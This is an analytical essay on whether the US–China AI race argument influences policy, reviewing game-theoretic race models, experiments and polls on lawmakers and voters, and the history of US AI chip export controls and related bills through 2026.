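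For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three ranges:

- if *C* is below about 1.6, both states race whatever the other does;
- if *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each races only if it expects the other to;
- if *C* is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a win, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Telling a government that defeat means total subordination therefore makes it willing to race at a higher level of danger. Warnings about losing control have the opposite effect because they raise *C*.

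Supporters of the speed version fear another outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the follower races. This happens, for example, when one state has a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale and *C* is 2. The leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, but it still prefers pausing to racing because pausing removes the risk of catastrophe whenever it wins.

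Even when both states "pause" in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, but without any risk. The model assumes that enough caution makes the technology perfectly safe, which makes pausing more attractive than a real moratorium might be. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Their affiliation matters mainly for the choice of assumptions, since anyone can check the algebra.

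Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, but much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It includes Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked.

### What the models leave out

All of these models treat a country or a team as a single player with one set of aims. In the US, companies decide how much to test their models, and Congress, the White House and the courts each control some of the rules. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party trying to keep the presidency may make short-term choices that are bad for the country. A company may also cut its precautions to beat an American competitor and mention China only when it has to justify the cuts.

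Safety measures do not always slow development, though most of the models assume they do. For example, a laboratory that protects its model weights from theft makes misuse less likely and makes it harder for a rival to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Stafford and his co-authors treat safety and research progress as complementary. A rule that improves both would not force a choice between safety and speed, and the speed version of the race argument depends on that choice.

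Theorists assume certain beliefs and calculate what follows from them, so their models can't show where those beliefs came from. None of the models shows that an official heeded the race argument.

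## Studies of lawmakers and voters

Researchers can test whether the race argument influences people by presenting it to a randomly chosen group and giving the others a different message or none. The selection must be random because the lawmakers who hear most about China may already differ from their colleagues, for example by sitting on defence committees. Only one such experiment on lawmakers seems to have been published, and its subjects were state legislators.

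### Experiments

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank in late 2021 to e-mail nearly all state legislative offices, more than 7,300 in total. Each office received one of six e-mails with information about AI and an invitation to a webinar.

Some e-mails told a story, some offered facts and a fact sheet, and some only described the think tank. Their theme was either technological and economic competition or ethics. A later article by Schiff and Schiff gives two examples of the stories, one about the growing competition between the US and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers recorded which offices clicked on a link, signed up for the webinar or attended it. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder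 to pick out flattering results afterwards.

Facts raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with the bare description of the think tank. These increases are relative, so if 50 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the description, 64 would have responded to the facts and 67 to a story. The competition theme did no better than the ethics theme with either party.

The story about a wrongful arrest worked just as well as the story about China. That counts somewhat against Samm Sacks's remark that in Washington one can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. But she was talking about the federal government, which, unlike state legislatures, controls the military and licenses exports. The legislators also received these e-mails a year before ChatGPT came out, when most of them had probably thought little about AI.

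"No better" also doesn't rule out a modest difference. If half of the offices got each theme and 5% of them responded, each theme drew about 180 responses, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 35. One theme could therefore have been almost a fifth more effective without the difference being distinguishable from chance.

The study measured clicks, which do not show how legislators would vote. More importantly, the legislators were not asked to do anything about China. Lobbyists who use the race argument want action, such as a vote against a bill, and a legislator may read a fact sheet about Chinese AI and still vote for the bill. The competition theme also mixed economics with geopolitics, so some of the offices that responded may have been thinking of jobs.

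Two other results are hard to apply to Congress because they suggest opposite conclusions. Offices in well-staffed, full-time legislatures engaged more, which suggests that congressional offices would too. But offices in states that had already passed AI laws engaged less, and congressional offices might also engage less because Congress had been hearing about Chinese AI since 2017.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tried the argument on the public. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, then a research group at Oxford, which published their survey of 2,000 Americans in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Everyone first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the US and China. One group read nothing more, and each of the other three read a short news article:

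- a nationalist article, in which a senior National Security Council official wanted the US to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China;
- a warning from Elon Musk that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- a similar warning from Stephen Hawking, with an appeal to use AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

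Neither the nationalist article nor Hawking's warning had a clear effect on support for either policy. Musk's warning lowered agreement with the military investment "by 27%", but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. If 60 people in 100 had supported the investment, a fall of 27% would leave 44 supporters, while a fall of 27 percentage points would leave 33. The figure could also mean 0.27 points on a five-point scale of agreement, because GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* gives another result from the survey in such points. That would be a modest effect, equivalent to about a quarter of readers moving one step, such as from agreeing to having no opinion.

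Even the direction of the effect may be wrong. Zhang and Dafoe compared three articles on each of two policies, and one of six comparisons can easily look significant by chance. Musk and Hawking also gave much the same warning about war. If the warning itself had changed people's minds, Hawking's should have had some effect too, unless his appeal to common humanity counteracted it.

The nationalist article's failure is weak evidence against the race argument, because the comparison group had already read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment measures the added effect of a call to stay ahead on people who have just read that there is a race. That may be the more relevant test for a member of Congress in 2026, who has heard about the race for years, but it can't show how the idea affects someone who hears it for the first time.

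Many respondents didn't think they had to choose between cooperating with China and investing more in military AI. Among those who wanted to cooperate, 29% also wanted more investment. Across the whole sample, the two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The correlation was −0.12 among those who had read Musk's warning, so they were slightly more inclined to treat the policies as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain that one policy can interfere with the other.

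*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the newest experiment on AI rules, examines how they are designed. It surveyed people in seven countries and used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge packages of rules whose features vary at random. It also asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation". Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India.

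Strong support for regulation in China is some evidence against the speed version of the race argument. But Chinese citizens can't vote for stricter rules, and some respondents may have given the answer they thought was safe. The question also didn't mention the possible downsides of regulation, or that a rival might gain from it.

### Tweets, hearings and official documents

Researchers can also look at what politicians say of their own accord. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected almost five million tweets that members of the public had tagged #AI, along with tweets about AI by members of Congress and articles in The New York Times. They all date from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used lists of keywords to sort them into three themes, one of which, competition, was mainly about losing an AI contest to China. His counts give these shares:

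| Theme | Public tweets (4.9 million) | Congressional tweets (1,477) | New York Times articles (5,773) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation and the economy | 19% | 28% | 90% |
| Ethics and social effects | 5% | 28% | 68% |
| Competition between countries | 4% | 13% | 69% |

A single keyword was enough for a text to count towards a theme, and a text could count towards several. A long newspaper article is almost certain to contain one, so the last column is weak evidence of what the articles were about. Comparing themes within the tweets is safer, and competition was the least common theme there for both the public and Congress.

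But the race argument was spreading quickly in Congress. It appeared in almost none of members' tweets about AI at the start of 2017 and in about a quarter by the end of 2019. Ethical worries, including those about bias and privacy, spread faster, from almost none of the tweets to about half.

Schiff then tested whether one group's tweets or articles could predict another's. In his first model, when public tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary swing, Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets about AI that week, 22% above its average. Tweets about innovation showed a similar pattern. For tweets about competition, the increase was under 4%, and chance alone would produce one at least that large 73% of the time. The New York Times had no clear effect on Congress's tweets about competition either. A second model, which followed all three groups at once and looked for effects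 in later weeks, gave much the same result for the public's influence.

This seems to rule out the simple explanation that voters grew alarmed about China and Congress followed, though the data are limited. Members of Congress posted only about one tweet a week on competition, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. People who tag their posts #AI aren't typical voters, and both groups may tweet more in the same week just because there is a lot of news.

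Schiff suggests that on this theme Congress was listening to experts on military and foreign affairs. That fits the dates, since Eric Schmidt gave his warning in November 2017 and Congress set up its AI commission the following August. But the study has no data on statements by the experts, companies and lobbyists whose influence is in question. Researchers could test the idea by adding those statements, with their dates, to the same models.

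Counting how often politicians mention a theme also doesn't show how much it influences their decisions. A politician could tweet about ethics twice as often as about China and still vote mainly on China. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the federal government's early AI policy, concludes that advocates of AI ethics had remarkable success in getting their concerns discussed, but officials mostly added those concerns to an older strategy with economic and geopolitical goals.

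For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach analyzed 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them by theme. Three beliefs recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in the national interest.

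The third belief, AI nationalism, is closest to the race argument. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators to balance security against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and wanted AI that would strengthen open societies.

Leach's examples don't fit her claim that senators got this belief from the industry. Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Rijul Gupta, who warned against copying Chinese regulation, testified at the fifth. The passages she quotes from industry witnesses at the first hearing don't mention China. This suggests that Coons was worried about China before the hearings began.

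Her second theme may matter more for the question of a pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," because "we right now have a gold rush". He was describing companies chasing money, and his reasoning didn't depend on China. Someone who already thinks this way can add the race argument to a speech without changing their conclusions.

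Leach chose the quotations to illustrate her themes and didn't count how often each theme came up, so a reader can't tell how much of the testimony was about AI nationalism. She also makes a small numerical error, saying that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants when 21 people testified.

The race argument does not appear in the results of *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026), which compares official documents on AI from the US, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025. Guo and Zhang used a computer to record which terms occurred within 15 words of each other, then drew a network of those terms for each government. The terms with the most links in the American network were "risk", "right", "AI" and "privacy". None of the 49 American terms that Guo and Zhang list refers to China, rivalry or a race. Near the word "safety", American officials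 tended to write about robustness and reliability, and Chinese officials about stability.

They conclude that the three governments don't regulate the same thing, and that this undermines explanations based on competition between them. That goes too far, because a rule about testing software has no reason to name a rival, even if fear of the rival decided how strict the rule would be. The result also depends on the choice of documents. The American example they name is Biden's executive order on AI, which was mostly about risks. A collection full of texts like Trump's AI Action Plan would produce a very different network. The result does show that officials could write much of American AI policy without mentioning the contest.

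### Polls

There is one small poll of lawmakers. After their experiment, Schiff and Schiff invited the same state legislators to fill in a questionnaire, and 129 of them, about 2%, did. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports the answers. The legislators had to choose between the view that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its risks not too hard to deal with, and the view that its social and ethical risks are a major concern. Overall, 73% chose the second view, as did 70% of Republicans. Almost two thirds thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait.

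The legislators who answered this optional survey were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and half of them may just have received an e-mail about its ethics. Still, the result suggests that in early 2022 many state legislators, including Republicans, started out fairly well disposed towards regulation. The innovation option didn't mention China, so nobody knows how many would have switched to it if it had. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as groups to listen to on AI policy. They may therefore be more receptive than Democrats to the race argument when companies make it.

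Pollsters have asked the public about the race much more directly. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults from that spring. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports the largest recent survey of all adults, with 3,488 respondents. Both surveys asked how important American leadership in AI is, without mentioning anything the country might have to give up for it.

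Other surveys asked people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI, shared a poll of 1,040 Americans with TIME in 2024. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) presents a survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, the polling firm where Swartz works.

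| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is it, from 0 to 10, that the US leads the world in AI? | 37% chose 10; 72% chose 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, in TIME | A "careful controlled approach", or moving as fast as possible to be first? | 75% in each party chose the careful approach |
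| The same poll | Use the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, or build it as fast as possible to outpace China? | 50% for stopping it; 23% for outpacing China |
| Change Research, April 2026, in Swartz | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority for stricter rules |

RAND took its result as "a resounding yes" to the White House's view that America must win, and wrote that the public seems to want winning to be a top national priority. But the respondents weren't comparing AI with other priorities, so someone who gave American leadership ten out of ten might also give ten to cancer research and clean water. Leadership is also different from the "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance that the White House wants.

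The results also depend on which answers are counted. Pew Research Center found that 43% considered leadership extremely or very important, but the figure rises to 77% when it includes people who called it somewhat important. RAND's 72% includes everyone who answered even slightly above the middle of the scale, so the two surveys may well have found much the same opinion.

In its first question, the AI Policy Institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the US. The only benefit it gave for the alternative was being first. This wording favored caution, because few people would choose to arm terrorists. A campaigner on the other side could have asked whether voters would rather stay ahead of China's army or wait for more paperwork, and would probably have got a large majority for speed.

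The Institute's second question is fairer because it names China and offers a decisive advantage over it. On that question, 23% chose racing, but the other option assumed that the US could stop every country from building powerful AI, which nobody knows how to do.

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of organisations for musicians, actors, writers and others, commissioned a poll that found wide support for AI guardrails and for protecting copyright. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported for Semafor that both were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The coalition has its own interest in the results, since it wants AI companies to respect copyright, while OpenAI wants them to have free use of copyrighted works. The finding ranks separate opinions by popularity, so it doesn't show what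 people would choose if rules and leadership came into conflict.

The Change Research survey comes closest to testing the speed version of the argument, because it paired stricter rules with the drawback that opponents of regulation warn about. Most voters still wanted the rules, and more Republicans supported them than opposed them. The firm had found something similar in March 2025, when it asked about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally.

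However, these voters were answering an abstract question. Respondents could interpret "stricter rules" as they liked, and "potentially" losing the lead is a mild threat. Opponents of a real bill would name a specific burden and a specific danger, such as Chinese hackers having better models than the Americans who have to stop them. Voters might then answer differently, though learning that the burden was a yearly report might also increase their support for the rules.

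### Wanting both

In the same March 2025 survey, a majority of voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI development. Swartz says that voters care about both safety and competition with China, but put safety first when they have to choose.

People who think most safety rules would delay American companies by only a few weeks can consistently want both the rules and a lead over China. Amodei argues that keeping advanced technology from China makes it possible to have both. Voters seem to support such restrictions. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Support was higher among Republicans (73%) than Democrats (59%).

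The public is less hawkish about trade in general. American Compass, a think tank interested in how the US could decouple its economy from China's, found that most Americans were sceptical of sharing technology with China but unsure what the threat was. Even among those it called China hawks, 55% preferred closer economic cooperation and 24% further separation. This result is more credible because it is probably not the one the think tank wanted.

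Many voters, then, accept that there is a contest and that losing it would be bad, but reject the conclusion that America should regulate less. This is a problem for anyone who expects the speed version of the argument to win over the public, though it may matter less in Congress, where members know more about particular bills and hear more from companies. Voters may also not care enough to punish lawmakers who disagree with them. When Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans about 13 problems with AI, a US–China arms race ranked near the middle in importance and likelihood combined, well behind surveillance and data privacy. The differences in importance alone were small, and the survey is old, but people may tell a pollster that an issue is important without ever thinking about it again.

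Believing that the US is behind doesn't seem to explain who cares about American leadership in AI. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the US was, although most measurements of the best models put the US ahead. A third weren't sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to believe that China was ahead (43% against 30%), but less likely to consider American leadership extremely or very important (34% against 54%). Women and men differed in the same way. If being told that China is winning made people want to race, one would expect the opposite pattern, but these groups differ in many other respects, so the comparison can't settle the question.

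Age made an even bigger difference than party. Of those aged 65 and over, 56% called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. RAND also found that older respondents tended to rate leadership as more important. People who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND infers that the worry comes from general attitudes to China and has little to do with AI. If so, a speaker who mentions China may be drawing on a feeling the audience already had, and facts about chips or models would do little to change it.

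None of these polls measures how the race argument affects opinion, because everyone in a survey got the same question. A pollster could measure this by asking half the sample whether they support a particular rule, and asking the other half the same question after a sentence saying that the rule would help China. The difference between the two halves' answers would be the effect of that sentence. Companies and campaign groups have probably run such tests in private before buying advertisements, but they have little reason to publish the results.

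### Federal decision-makers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing the race argument on members of Congress, their staff or the officials who write export rules. Researchers could brief half of the congressional offices on competition with China, brief the other half on something else, and later compare which members sponsor or vote for a bill. But staff in the two groups would talk to each other, and members hear about China from so many people that one more briefing might make no difference.

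Congress is also too small for such an experiment to reliably detect a modest effect. It has 535 voting members, so each group would have about 267. For a bill that roughly half of Congress supports, the groups could differ by as much as eight percentage points through chance alone. If the argument swayed 5% of members, the experiment would probably miss it, even though those 27 people could decide a close vote.

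## Decisions on selling AI chips to China

There are no experiments on how the race argument affects federal officials, so the best evidence is what they have done. Officials have made many decisions on chip exports, both tightening and loosening the rules since 2022, and supporters of each approach have claimed to be helping America win.

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Tighter |
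| October 2023 | It extends the limits to chips exported to other countries for Chinese companies | Tighter |
| January 2025 | It issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
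| Summer 2025 | It lets the H20 back into China in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | It permits sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | It restricts the renting of chips in foreign data centres to Chinese companies | Tighter |

### The Biden rules

BIS gave military reasons for the October 2022 rule. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the aim as keeping China from obtaining processors that could support advanced AI and military applications. The evidence that the race argument also mattered comes from the careers of the people behind the rule and officials' later statements.

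According to Transformer, WIRED traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One was Jason Matheny of the National Security Commission on AI, who had earlier studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, also became White House technology advisers.

The timing supports this account, because the commission called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment 19 months before the rule. But officials' careers don't reliably show their motives, because CSET and the commission both studied military AI, and an official from either could have cared mainly about Chinese weapons.

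Axios's account of private briefings reveals more about motives, but it dates from January 2025, more than two years after the rule. Axios wrote that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior officials came back to China. According to Transformer, these officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the rule. The briefings are therefore better evidence about the Diffusion Rule, which BIS published that month in 2025. Jake Sullivan's later recollection that he took office expecting a Chinese challenge does cover the period before the rule.

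Neither Nvidia's lobbying nor government revenue can explain the 2022 rule, which reduced American chipmakers' sales and earned the government nothing. The remaining explanations, military concerns and the race, overlap. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026) quotes Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who argued that computing power sold to China for civilian use is "the same compute" that its military uses. An official who agreed with Mast would restrict sales to the whole country even without the race argument.

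Still, Sullivan's stated aim in September 2022 was the largest possible lead, which goes well beyond denying China any particular weapon. The race argument probably made the controls broader than military worries alone would have. Only drafts or minutes from before the decision could show by how much, and nobody seems to have published any.

BIS tightened the rule in October 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that exporters could no longer send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not expressly mention renting chips, so Chinese companies rented them instead of buying them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

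Washington took three years to close this gap. The delay can be explained by the limits of BIS's legal authority, even if officials believed that nothing mattered more than keeping computing power from China. BIS had advised companies that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and it had urged Congress to extend its authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bill never became law.

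Five days before Biden left office, BIS published the Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also covered some model weights. In May 2025 Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce it. Industry and American allies had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

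David Sacks justified this change of course by defining winning the AI race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". He may have believed this, but the rule was unpopular and the previous administration had issued it in its last week, so the new administration hardly needed his argument to drop it.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. By August the administration had reversed itself and agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China if they gave the government 15% of the revenue. Neither the H20's capabilities nor the AI race explains the reversal, because the chip had not changed and officials had talked about the race throughout.

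In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision by saying that the administration had included the H20 in a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, for which American manufacturers depend on China. The government's 15% share suggests that money also played a part. That share is hard to reconcile with the denial version of the race argument, because collecting it does not reduce any help the chips give China's army.

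Trump went further in December 2025. After a summit with Xi Jinping, he said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with a case-by-case review, under these conditions:

- the exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
- shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the company sells for use in the US;
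- buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening of their own customers;
- an independent laboratory in the US must test the chips.

The last condition meant that chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the US on their way to China, and the US charged a 25% tariff on them when they entered.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is the export version of the argument, but the limit on quantity makes sense only if the aim is also for China to have fewer chips than America. The administration limited quality too, in line with the denial version. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that it never granted Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China. The H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best. Sullivan had rejected that kind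 of policy in 2022, arguing that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. Trump and Biden therefore disagreed about how large a lead America needs, which can't be determined from the claim that America must win.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff at BIS to approve the sales faster. Their account suggests that he wanted the sales to happen, but it doesn't explain why.

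### Two theories of how to win

Supporters of the denial version see chips as an advantage that America has and China lacks. At the conference where he accused sellers of mortgaging the country's future, Dario Amodei said chips may be the only advantage the US still holds. Transformer quotes his warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Mast concedes that China gains something by fusing its civilian and military industries, but calls American chips the "keystone" of the contest. Senator Banks says that in a war "you don't give your enemy your best weapons".

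Supporters of the export version worry that China will make its own chips if it can't buy American ones. A developer who builds on Nvidia's chips also adopts the software that runs on them, and switching later is expensive. Sacks would therefore rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a strong reason to make its own. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He added that the United States should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

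In the Townhall opinion piece *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares AI chips to commercial satellites. In 1998 he voted to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and the American industry suffered. He fears the same will happen with chips, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

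The precedent is a good warning about controls on products that other countries can already make. It applies less well to chips that nobody outside a few American companies can match, though others will eventually match them. He also argues that restrictions deprive American companies of money for research. That would be a serious loss if Nvidia could not sell the chips elsewhere, but in November 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that new export limits would not reduce its total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports both her statement and a bank's forecast that the limits could cost Nvidia $44 billion or more in data centre revenue the next year.

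The H200 gave both theories a partial test. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that Washington had licensed more buyers but hardly any chips had arrived. The main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had an American licence for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November around 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong.

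This is a problem for the export version of the argument, because allowing sales can't keep Chinese developers on American technology if their own government won't let them buy it. Sacks could reply that the controls made Beijing distrust American suppliers. He may be right, since they prompted a crash programme to make chips in China, but lifting them three years later did not restore Beijing's trust.

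The danger that Amodei described was also slow to appear, because few of the chips reached the mainland. The sales may still have done harm, since Chinese companies could use the chips they kept abroad. Nvidia sold these companies $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped. Kress announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason.

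### Access, revenue and bargaining

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, thinks that Huang bought the policy. In her opening statement, which Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, reproduces, she listed:

- the $1 million Huang gave to Trump's inauguration;
- another $1 million to dine with him at Mar-a-Lago;
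- $25 million that Nvidia pledged for a White House ballroom;
- Trump's own Nvidia shares, apparently worth tens of millions.

Huang also travelled to China on Air Force One. When he resigned in November after admitting to several affairs, Trump pressed the board to take him back, and it did after 11 days. Huang testified that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return and did not know Trump owned Nvidia shares, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

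Huang's access to Trump clearly helped him make his case. The H200 decision followed months of his lobbying, and a company without such access would probably not have got so far. But access and personal favor don't explain all of the administration's decisions. It restricted the H20 three months after the inauguration and never allowed Blackwell sales, although Huang wanted to sell both in China.

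The money the government collected seems too small to have been the main motive. Even if Nvidia had paid the 25% tariff on all $2.4 billion of its sales that quarter, the government would have received $600 million, less than it spends in an hour. Trump may have valued the cut, whatever its size, as proof that he had struck a good deal.

Bargaining with Beijing is the explanation that best fits the dates. Lutnick tied the H20 to the magnets, and the H200 announcement followed a summit. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* describes the H200 licences as an arrangement that Washington and Beijing negotiated. However, if Xi had asked for the H200, he would probably have let Chinese companies take delivery. He may have wanted the concession more than the chips, or changed his mind as Huawei's output grew. The evidence for bargaining is stronger for the H20,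 because Lutnick, an American official, made the connection himself.

The export version is still relevant under any of these explanations, because it allowed the administration to describe the sales as part of beating China. An administration that says America must do so could not easily admit to trading chips for magnets or doing Huang a favour. The public evidence shows more clearly that officials used the export version to justify the reversals than that it caused them, although Sacks and Sriram Krishnan may have favoured the reversals solely because of it.

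### The rental rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026 BIS moved back towards denying China access to AI chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of processing power, as BIS measures it, to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so a Chinese company could rent roughly 760 of them before the rule applied.

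WilmerHale calls the limit low because the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a small order without a licence. The two figures apply to different transactions, but officials who had found Biden's rule too restrictive were now stricter than he was in one respect. They also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass chips on.

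*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes BIS as saying the rule was meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips to train advanced models. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) quotes a broader reason, that foreign actors could use the computing power to threaten American security and foreign policy. BIS restricted Chinese AI companies in general, not only military users, with an exception for systems that only recommend products or content. This suggests that it wanted to slow the development of Chinese models.

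In an unusual line, the announcement also describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale takes this as evidence that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The agencies all served a president who wanted to win the race, so they must have disagreed about something else, such as how to win it or what the rule would cost.

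BIS published the rule days after Huang's resignation. One of his affairs was with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. American officials accuse her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and are investigating whether the company smuggled chips to China. The scandal may have hastened the rule's release, but it doesn't easily explain 132 pages of regulation. The rule also doesn't look like a concession to Beijing, since it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. Trump may have wanted the rule as leverage, but of his administration's chip decisions, this one has the fewest explanations that compete with the denial version.

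### The bills in Congress

Congress has been trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. In 2025 Banks attached his GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, to the annual defence bill. Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove it, with the White House's support. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports Banks's claim that the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. A month later BIS made protection of American supply a condition of H200 sales. The condition looks like a concession to Banks's concern, but it left BIS to decide whether a seller had met it.

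Three bills are now part of the negotiations over the next defence bill:

- *AI OVERWATCH*, by Banks and Mast, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- *The Chip Security Act* would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- *The MATCH Act* would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and let Washington impose controls on their companies if talks failed.

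The Senate included AI OVERWATCH in its version of the NDAA in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). At the end of September, Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to get the chip provisions removed, as they had managed the year before. They argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip industry, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which cites Politico.

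This time the lobbying seems to have failed. By early December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill with minor changes. The negotiators had softened the MATCH Act slightly to let foreign companies service restricted machines in China with American permission. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for decades.

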